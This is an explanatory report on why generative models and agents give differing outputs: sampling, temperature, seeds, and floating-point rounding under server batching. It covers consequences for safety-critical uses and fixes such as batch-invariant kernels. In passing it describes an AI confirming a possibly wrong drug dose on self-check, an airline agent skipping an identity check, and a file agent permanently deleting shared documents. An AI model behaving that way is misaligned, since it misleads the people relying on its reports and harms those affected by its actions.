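# Non-determinism and unreliable self-checking in generative and agentic AI, and their consequences for safety-critical systems

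## What it means for an AI system to be deterministic, predictable or reliable

Generative AI models produce text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training. Most can give different outputs for the same input, and a wrong output can be as fluent as a right one. These properties matter much more when the output steers a vehicle or sets the dose of a drug than when someone wants ideas for a birthday speech.

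In a hypothetical case, a nurse types a child's weight and blood results into a language model and asks how much of an antibiotic to give. The model returns 120 milligrams. A colleague sends the same text a minute later and gets 210 milligrams. When each of them asks the model to check its answer, it replies that the dose is correct.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Mary Cummings (2025) argues that variable output, weak spatial reasoning and weak self-checking together make generative AI unfit to control any system whose failure could injure or kill. She would keep it out of these systems until engineers can reliably predict when it will produce falsehoods.

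People in this debate often use "deterministic", "predictable" and "reliable" interchangeably, though the words mean different things. The differences are easier to see if you know roughly how AI systems work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. The model takes the text so far as a sequence of tokens and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so every token gets a positive probability, higher scores give higher probabilities, and the probabilities add up to one.

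*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which the text so far is "refund order please" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, each standing for something a customer-service program might do next.

| Candidate token | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 |
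| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 |

The program then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, and then it looks up the order. Or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then it escalates the case about one time in five. A setting called temperature adjusts how often the draw picks less probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

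The model generates text one token at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations. The two nurses' answers may have diverged at a single token, the first in the number.

Given the same text, learned weights and numerical conditions, the model performs the same multiplications and arrives at the same probabilities, so chance need not enter until a token is drawn from them. Hydari and Iqbal apply this to "reasoning" models too, which write out long working before they answer. This working is also a string of tokens, so two runs can reason differently because different tokens were drawn early on.

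### From a model to an agent

Text alone changes nothing in the world. A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats its output as instructions and carries them out. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as a loop with a state, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any stored memory or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world (files, databases, the clock). In their notation one round of the loop runs

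S(r) → Y(r) → A(r) → O(r) → S(r+1).

The program converts the parts of the state S that it needs into text and sends the text to the model, which generates an output Y token by token. The program parses Y into an action A, such as a database query or a refund. The action returns an observation O, such as a customer record or an error message. The program adds O to the state, and round r+1 begins.

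An agent that generates a different token may take a different action, whereas in an ordinary chat the change may affect only the wording. For example, a database query for customers whose status is "active" differs by only a few tokens from one for customers whose status is "active or pending", but the two can return different customers.

Cummings uses "agentic AI" more broadly, for any system that acts on its own through a series of tasks towards a goal. Her definition includes self-driving cars, even those with no generative model. From here on, "agent" means only a system with a generative model inside the loop.

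### Deterministic and reproducible

A system is deterministic if it always gives exactly the same output for the same input and internal state. For a program that draws tokens at random, the internal state includes the state of its random number generator. This is normally a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, it produces the same numbers in the same order.

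Hydari and Iqbal provide a short script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, and gives both the same seed. Each copy then generates 40 tokens, sampling each one from the 50 most likely candidates. On matched software and hardware, the two copies should produce identical text even though both are sampling. Similarly, statisticians describe a simulation that uses random numbers in terms of probability, but anyone with the seed and the same set-up can repeat a given run exactly.

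Cummings therefore overstates the case when she defines neural networks as non-deterministic, meaning that their outputs will differ on every run. Outputs often repeat, and engineers can ensure that they do under controlled conditions. Her description does fit what many users experience, since people who use a commercial service have little or no control over its internal state.

A system is reproducible if the same person or someone else can run it again and get the same result. Determinism helps with this but does not guarantee it. If an agent reads a live web page before it answers, its answer could change when the page changes, even if every component is deterministic. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing. Anyone who wants to repeat an agent's run therefore also needs a record of what its tools returned and what its memory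 held.

Deterministic, reproducible output can still be wrong. A calculator that returns 5 for 2+2 every time is deterministic, and anyone can reproduce its wrong answer. If the hospital had made its model deterministic, both nurses would have received the same figure for the antibiotic, quite possibly the wrong one, and they would have lost the only sign that something was wrong.

### Predictable

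A system is predictable if it behaves within limits that someone can state in advance, even if its individual outputs vary. A fair die is non-deterministic for practical purposes, since nobody knows the next throw. But every throw will be between one and six, and in 6,000 throws the number of sixes will fall between 940 and 1,060 more than 95% of the time. By contrast, a pseudo-random number generator is fully deterministic, but anyone without the seed can only guess its next number.

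*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. For generative models, these outcomes are often more useful to forecast than the exact output. The paper gives the example of a company that orders a marketing speech and wants the wording to be original, even surprising. The company still needs to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy.

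Its main illustration is a set of six imaginary driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is, and a simple curve with that one variable forecasts it quite well. System B's depends in the same way on fog. Forecasting C and D requires both variables. The results for E and F are scattered so irregularly that a simple formula will not capture them, and there may be no pattern to capture. The operator of A can therefore choose roads that suit the system, while the operator of F has little information beyond the 62.5% average.

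The paper concludes that the more predictable system is preferable, other things being equal. Its abstract goes further and ranks predictability above performance. That ranking needs a limit, since a car that never starts is entirely predictable but useless. Elsewhere, the paper treats predictability and performance as a trade-off.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictable" in a narrower sense. An agent is predictable if its stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence, and if that confidence tends to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. This definition concerns how well the agent rates its own work. Engineers might still be able to state firm limits on the behaviour of a system that rates itself badly, for instance because a mechanical stop prevents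 it from moving too far.

### Reliable and correct

Reliability has a settled meaning in engineering. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, takes its definition from an international standard. Under that definition, reliability means that an item can do its job in stated conditions, for a stated period, without failing. Engineers usually express this as a probability.

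The classical definition of reliability is hard to apply to a language-model agent. Rabanser and colleagues note that it assumes an agreed idea of failure, knowledge of the demands the system will meet, and bounded operating conditions. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as failure. It may also meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed at design time, and its environment changes over time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure behaviours that can be observed today, such as consistency from run to run, but acknowledge that this does not replace the formal guarantees required by safety standards.

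Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that nobody can meaningfully call a system reliable without a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence can go out of date when the operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool, and the affected parts then need testing again.

An accuracy figure doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. To distinguish them, the researchers take the share p of successful runs on each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 because its p is 1 or 0 on every task. The second agent's p approaches 0.6 on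 every task over enough runs, so its score approaches 0.04.

The first agent is not reliable despite its score of 1, because it still fails four tasks in ten. Its owners can identify those tasks and either fix the failures or stop using the agent for them. The agent would then be reliable on the tasks it still handles. Restricting the second agent to fewer tasks would not make it more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is automatically consistent. But they argue that better models will eliminate inconsistency this way only if they reach perfect accuracy, which current models do not do on realistic agent tasks.

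An output is correct if it is true, or does what the task required, on that one occasion. One of the nurses' two figures may have been correct, but that is little evidence that the figure for the next patient will be. Two different outputs can also both be correct, as when a model explains the same rule in different words, so variation alone does not prove an error.

Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning. They would also count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a human. This standard is stricter than checking only the answer, and it seems right for safety-critical work. Rabanser and colleagues give an example that shows why. An airline's agent changes a booking as asked but skips the identity check because the caller already knows the booking reference. The caller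 is genuine, so no harm results, but the agent would have done the same for someone who had guessed the reference.

### Hallucination, self-verification and safety-critical systems

Cummings defines a hallucination as a response that the model has fabricated in whole or in part. Cummings also notes that some people prefer the term "confabulation" and that researchers still dispute how to define and measure hallucination. Pan and colleagues mention that a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court.

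Hallucination and non-determinism are separate faults. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, but that token may not belong to a true sentence. If everything is held fixed, a model that invents a reference will repeat it word for word.

Self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own output is correct. When the nurse asks the model to check its figure, the same model takes in the question along with its earlier answer and generates a confirmation token by token, as it did the answer. The confirmation may reflect something the model learned about doses in training, or it may just be the most likely reply to that sort of question. Researchers disagree about how far models can check themselves, and Cummings cites work on both sides. An external verifier checks the output independently of the model's judgement. In the hospital, it could be a small program that calculates the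 permitted range from the child's weight and rejects any dose outside it.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly or indirectly injure or kill people. Because indirect harm counts, the category is wide and includes the dosing model, even though the model can affect the child only through a nurse.

In safety-critical systems the severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency, but accuracy measures only frequency. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, both with 80% accuracy. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, and someone corrects it in seconds. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

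## Random choice built into generation

The two nurses most likely got different doses because the program drew tokens at random. How often a draw picks something other than the top token depends on the temperature, which enters the softmax formula as a divisor:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the raw score of token i, T is the temperature, exp(x) means e to the power of x, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. When T = 1, dividing by T leaves the scores unchanged.

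Suppose that when the model reaches the dose, only three tokens have a real chance of being chosen. "120" has a score of 2.0, "210" has 1.5, and "I", which would begin the sentence "I need to know what the infection is", has 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87, so the probability of "120" is 7.39/12.87, or 57%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 3 and 0, the exponentials become 54.60, 20.09 and 1, and the probability of "120" rises to 72%.

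| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "120" | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| "210" | 27% | 35% | 36% |
| "I" | 1% | 8% | 17% |
| Chance that two runs agree | 59% | 46% | 38% |

Two runs agree if both pick "120", both pick "210" or both pick "I". At temperature 1, the probability of agreement is 0.574² + 0.348² + 0.078², or about 0.46, so the nurses had about a 0.54 probability of getting different tokens at this point.

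At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. If "120" scores half a point higher than "210", it is 1.6 times as likely at temperature 1, 2.7 times at 0.5 and about 148 times at 0.1. The formula is undefined at temperature zero because it divides by the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal note that programs usually treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to use greedy or near-greedy decoding.

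### How one token changes the rest

The chosen token becomes part of the input, so if the model goes on to explain the dose to the nurses, its explanation will tend to fit that number. For a child weighing 12 kilograms, it might continue with "10 milligrams per kilogram" after 120 and "17.5 milligrams per kilogram" after 210. Each explanation agrees with its own figure, so neither nurse would notice a contradiction.

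Even small chances of disagreement add up over a long answer. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, they would produce the same 200-token answer only about 13% of the time. Once they differ, each run continues from a different text. The runs may still reach the same conclusion in different words, but this is not guaranteed.

### Top-k and top-p

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains thousands that make no sense at any point in a text. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability can be significant, and a long answer gives the program many chances to draw one. Developers use two settings to exclude these tokens.

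Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 at temperature 1, "120" rises to 62% and "210" to 38%.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least p. With p = 0.9 it also keeps "120" and "210", since together they have 92%. The number of tokens kept changes with each token generated. If one token has 95%, top-p keeps only that token, whereas top-k with k = 2 still keeps two. If the probability is spread over hundreds of plausible words, top-p can keep hundreds.

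These cut-offs remove options to which the model gives a low probability, and these sometimes include the sensible answer. In the dosing example, both settings remove "I", which would have led to a request for more information, arguably the best of the three replies.

### What a seed fixes

To draw a token, a program can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability. At temperature 1, "120" covers 0 to 0.574, "210" covers 0.574 to 0.922, and "I" covers the rest. The program then gets a number from the pseudo-random number generator and picks the token whose interval contains it. If the number is 0.70, the program picks "210".

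With the same seed, the generator produces 0.70 again. But at temperature 0.5 the interval for "120" extends to 0.721, so 0.70 now selects "120". The seed fixes only the random numbers, and the intervals still change with the prompt, the model or the temperature.

This limits how useful a seed is on a commercial service. Cohere, which sells access to its models, tells customers that using the same seed in consecutive requests will produce the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

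Fixing the seed does not make the correct answer more likely either. About 35% of the seeds the hospital could choose would give every nurse a dose that begins with "210".

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn in training to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the program fills a grid with random numbers, and the model removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the prompt. The starting noise strongly influences the layout, so the same prompt with different noise might put a dog on the left of the picture or on the right. A seed fixes the starting noise, so using the same seed, prompt, model and software usually produces the same picture. Some versions add fresh noise during generation, and the seed then has to fix that noise too.

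### Why developers keep the randomness

The simplest reason for random choice is variety. Someone who asks for ten birthday speeches wants ten different ones. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can also make a single text repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. A guide from the University of New Mexico describes the usual advice as low temperature for facts and code and high temperature for creative writing, but questions whether more varied output is more creative.

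Some problem-solving methods also need randomness. In one, called self-consistency, a program samples several worked solutions to the same problem and takes the most common final answer. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, cite large gains from this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. If each solution had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right about 68% of the time, while five identical greedy runs would be no more accurate than one.

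Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models on tasks that can be scored, also depends on random choice. The model attempts the same problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable. If all the attempts were identical, the program would have no better attempts to reinforce.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, presents deterministic inference as a requirement for on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own current outputs. Inference means running the model to produce outputs, as distinct from adjusting its weights. The model's tokens can still be drawn at random under this requirement. The training program needs the probability of each drawn token, so the arithmetic must give the same probabilities each time.

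### The case against forced determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make identical output their default goal. A language model computes a distribution over possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest of that distribution.

They report that greedy decoding misleads people in four ways. Models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail when testers reword or reorder it. Abilities that appear as models grow larger can vanish from the scores. Voting and similar methods lose accuracy when every attempt follows the same path. Rare dangerous outputs show up only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts.

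The dosing example supports the point about hidden uncertainty. Under greedy decoding every nurse gets 120 milligrams, and the output doesn't show that the model gave 43% of the probability to other tokens. A developer with access to the probabilities can see this split in a single run without sampling, because the model calculates them before the program picks a token. Samples are still useful for longer answers, where probabilities for single tokens don't show whether differently worded answers agree in substance.

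Testing can easily miss rare failures in any product that samples its outputs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 runs. A tester who runs the prompt 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Greedy decoding would show only the model's default answer, even though the product's users might get the dangerous one every day.

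If the product itself used greedy decoding, the rare answer would normally not reach anyone who typed that prompt. The risk would come from other wordings, which testers can also try on a deterministic system. So the finding about reworded prompts is a good reason to test more prompts, but it isn't evidence against determinism.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes an attack repeatable once discovered. This is true, but randomness gives little protection, because attackers can try again. If a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeatability also helps the engineers who have to fix the weakness, because they need to reproduce it.

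The main problem with Joshi and colleagues' case is that it ties deterministic computation to greedy decoding. They distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental differences in arithmetic, but they define bitwise determinism, in which runs match down to the last bit, in a way that rules out sampling.

Sampled output can still be repeatable, as in Hydari and Iqbal's script, where two copies of GPT-2 share a seed. If the arithmetic is repeatable, a tester can run a prompt with seeds 1 to 3,000, examine the range of answers, and replay any dangerous run exactly by reusing its seed.

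Repeatable arithmetic would also help with distributional reproducibility, one of two goals that Joshi and colleagues prefer to bitwise determinism. It means that the frequencies of different answers stay stable across seeds, hardware and server load. Repeatable arithmetic helps by keeping accidental numerical differences from mixing with the model's own uncertainty. Their other goal is semantic stability, meaning that the substance of an answer survives small changes and repeated sampling. They also accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, checking that an update has broken nothing, and some scientific audits.

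Their case is therefore convincing as advice on testing but much weaker as an objection to deterministic systems. A hospital could sample thousands of answers before installing the dosing model and still decide that the same text should always produce the same dose once the model is in use.

### What users can still control in 2026

The hospital needs access to the settings to do either of these things, but the largest providers have been withdrawing them. Developers noticed when their programs stopped working. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a GPT-5 nano user posted an error message showing that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. Others in the thread had gone back to the older GPT-4.1. Another developer found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejected custom settings, and in April 2026 started the thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating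 from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, asking what could replace temperature zero.

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom temperature or top-p values. It also does not return log probabilities, so developers have to estimate the model's uncertainty from repeated samples. The entries for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol don't mention temperature, so it is unclear whether the restriction applies to those models.

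Anthropic narrowed the controls in stages. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for 2026, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k causes an error on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can cause one on Haiku 5.5, released in October. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives similar limits for that model on Amazon's cloud service. Temperature must be 1.0 and top-p at least 0.99, so customers there can't choose greedy decoding.

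OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores these settings for Sonnet 5 without returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A programmer who sets the temperature to zero there will still get an answer and may believe the setting worked.

Temperature zero never guaranteed identical output. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Anthropic has said so. A forum user in *Temperature=0 is this deterministic?* quotes older OpenAI documentation that called such output only "mostly deterministic". Yet OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs the API* recommends temperature zero for repeatable results, then lists reasons why they may still differ. Atil and colleagues (2024) found differences between runs at settings that should have been deterministic.

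Users of the newest Claude models have other controls, but these serve different purposes. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an effort setting, which adjusts how much the model reasons before it answers, and structured outputs, which keep the answer in a format the developer specifies. A hospital could require the dose to be a number in a certain field, but 120 and 210 would both meet that requirement. Users also can't switch off the model's reasoning, which adds tokens before the answer and so gives two runs more chances to diverge.

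Cohere still offers both temperature and a seed for a model it released in May 2026. A hospital could also download a model with published weights and run it on its own computers. The hospital would then control the temperature, top-k, top-p and seed, and no provider could change the model without its knowledge.

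## Rounding errors and server load: different answers with the randomness switched off

Suppose the hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers and sets the temperature to zero, so that no step depends on a random draw. The two nurses could still get different doses, because the tokens' scores can change slightly from one request to the next. If the two highest-scoring tokens have almost the same score, a slight change can reverse their order, and the model then picks a different token.

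In September 2025, Horace He explained in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* why a model can give different answers to the same prompt with the randomness switched off. Computers round the results of additions, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. That order depends on how many requests a shared server is processing, so other users' requests can change the answer.

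### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, so they have to round results that don't fit. Thinking Machines gives a decimal example with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer stores 1,250.

This makes a total depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

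In computers, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c) as it does in mathematics. An extreme example is 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20. If the computer works from left to right, it loses the 0.1 when adding it to the huge number, and the answer is 0. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 0.1. Horace He added four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

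The size of the errors depends on the number format. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number that can be represented above 1 is about 1.008. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for digits, so its steps are eight times finer. In FP32, which has 32 bits, the next number above 1 is about 1.0000001.

### How other users' requests change the order

A model computes its logits through billions of additions, mostly in matrix multiplications, where each result is a sum of thousands of products. Large models usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, and engineers write kernels to divide the work in whatever way is fastest for the size of the operation.

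A server normally processes several requests together as a batch. A large batch contains enough separate sums to occupy every core, so each core can add up whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores, and combines the partial totals. This groups the same numbers differently, which can change the rounding.

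Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. He then multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The other rows should make no difference, but the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The numbers in this test were large. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, some of them close to a million.

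The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines points out that the server can still count as deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But a nurse sends only one of those requests and can't see the others, so for her the answer changes for no visible reason.

The hospital could avoid the problem by processing one request at a time. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) rejects this option because it severely reduces the number of tokens a server can produce per second.

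### Why thread order is mostly the wrong explanation

Many accounts attribute the differing answers to the order in which parallel threads finish. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number, and each adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of the additions then varies from run to run, and so does the rounding. This kind of addition is called an atomic add, and some GPU programs use it.

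As an example of this account, Horace He quotes a passage from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). According to the passage, parallel operations can yield different results depending on execution order. The paper then attributes that order to thread scheduling.

He objects that the forward pass, the calculation from the text to the logits, typically contains no atomic adds, because there are usually enough separate sums to keep the cores busy. Where a kernel has to split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. If thread order were responsible, his 1,000 repeated multiplications should have given varying results. Atomic adds do matter in training, where one common operation is much slower without them.

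Experiments with image generators support his explanation. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) repeated whole batches of requests under the same conditions and got identical pictures each time. Changing the batch size or the type of GPU changed the pictures.

Yuan and colleagues' mistake about the mechanism doesn't affect their measurements, because they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware. But it does affect the choice of remedy. Engineers can't easily control which thread finishes first, but they can write kernels that add in the same order for every batch size.

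### From a rounding error to a different word

For most tokens, rounding errors don't change which one the model chooses. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test questions 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen questions and recorded the probability of each candidate token. They used BF16 and four types of GPU, including one made by Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar on every GPU and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

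The logits moved by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the difference comes from softmax. With only two candidates, the probability of one of them is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)),

where g is the gap between its logit and the other's. If a rounding error adds 0.05 to the gap, a probability of 50% becomes 51.2%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.05%. A token that completes a half-written word is usually safe, while a choice between two equally natural words is not.

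Yuan and colleagues show one such choice. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding picked "know". In another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it picked "have". These percentages imply that the gap between the two words' logits shrank from about 0.125 to almost nothing. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits lay in that range, the smallest change the format allows was enough to change the word.

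A change of that size would not overturn the dosing model's half-point lead for "120". For another child, though, the two leading doses could be nearly tied, or the model could reach a near-tie earlier in its reasoning and reason differently from that point on.

Rounding also affects sampled output with a fixed seed. It slightly moves the boundaries between the tokens' intervals, so a random number close to a boundary can select a different token.

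### How often the text changes

To see how often this happens, Horace He gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs, each 1,000 tokens long, produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two users who gave the model this prompt would have less than an 8% chance of getting the same text.

All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The larger group split again at later near-ties.

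Gond and colleagues found the same pattern on 350 requests from a collection of chatbot conversations. They ran each request alone and then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two responses were often identical for the first several hundred tokens. After the first difference, they rarely matched for more than a token or two.

These experiments don't show whether the changes affect correctness. Yuan and colleagues tested this on problems with known answers. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding in all 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems.

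| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME'24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, has only 30, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, even though the wording of almost every answer differed between settings. Most changes in wording did not affect whether the final answer was correct.

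The 12 settings also vary both the hardware, which an operator controls, and the batch size, which depends on traffic. In an appendix, where the hardware is fixed and only the batch size changes, the first model's standard deviation on AIME'24 was between 3.3 and 13.5 points, though each figure comes from just three runs. Batch size alone can therefore change which problems a model solves, but three runs per figure are too few to estimate how often.

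Reasoning models are more vulnerable to rounding errors because they write far more tokens before they answer, and because their two most likely next tokens are often very close in probability. In BF16, the length of the first model's answers to the same AIME'24 problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens on average.

Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found that they varied less. The two groups measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch on a single GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size.

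### Pictures from a fixed seed

Image generators can also produce different outputs on a busy server, even with a fixed seed. Conde and colleagues tested six models on three types of GPU. For each prompt, they generated one image alone and others in batches, usually of eight, with the same seed.

For five of the six models, every batched picture in the main comparison differed from the one made alone. The exception was HiDream-O1, whose batched pictures matched those made alone in BF16 and in an 8-bit integer format, but not in an 8-bit floating-point format.

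The size of the difference varied widely between models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, FLUX 3 Klein scored 0.999 in BF16, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Janus-Pro scored 0.23 with greedy decoding on ten prompts, and a little over 0.4 on a larger set of 100. The two models with very large differences, Janus-Pro and Emu3.5, build a picture one token at a time, so a single flipped token can probably change everything after it, as in text.

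Most of the batched pictures were as good as the originals. But when Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard, the digits were correct if it made the picture alone and wrong or corrupted if it made the picture in a batch. Many of the prompts asked for fine stripes and grids, where small numerical changes are most likely to show, so ordinary pictures may change less.

Conde and colleagues also tested whether the content of the other requests mattered. They placed each of four Janus-Pro prompts in batches of eight, varying the other prompts and its position. Each prompt produced the same picture in every batch, but a different one when run alone. In this small test, the number of requests affected the picture, but the content of the other requests did not.

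### Fixing the order of addition

The most direct remedy is batch invariance, meaning a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines achieved this by rewriting the kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up many numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token to keep them in a similar range. The kernel has to average their squares, which requires a sum. In the batch-invariant version, one core always computes the whole sum for a token. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but Horace He accepts this because small batches finish quickly.

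The batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication divides the table of results into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it from beginning to end. When the batch is small, standard kernels split the sums between cores or switch to chip instructions that add in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch. It was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library in Horace He's test, but Gond and colleagues measured a slowdown of 63% on their own GPU.

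A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention calculates a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens, whose data the server caches to avoid recomputing it. A single core would take too long to process a long text, so the kernel splits the sum. Standard kernels divide the text evenly into as many pieces as they need to occupy the cores. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and two of 500 when it is busy.

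The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. The kernel also has to treat cached and new tokens as one sequence. Suppose it works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It would need five blocks to process the two groups separately (three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones) but only four to process them together, and the different grouping changes the rounding.

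With all three kernels in place, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, Horace He requested 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, took 26 seconds. His first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard version.

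### Using more precise numbers

Yuan and colleagues propose making the rounding errors smaller instead of keeping the order of addition constant. In FP32 the order still affects the result, but the errors are so small that they rarely change which of two tokens ranks higher.

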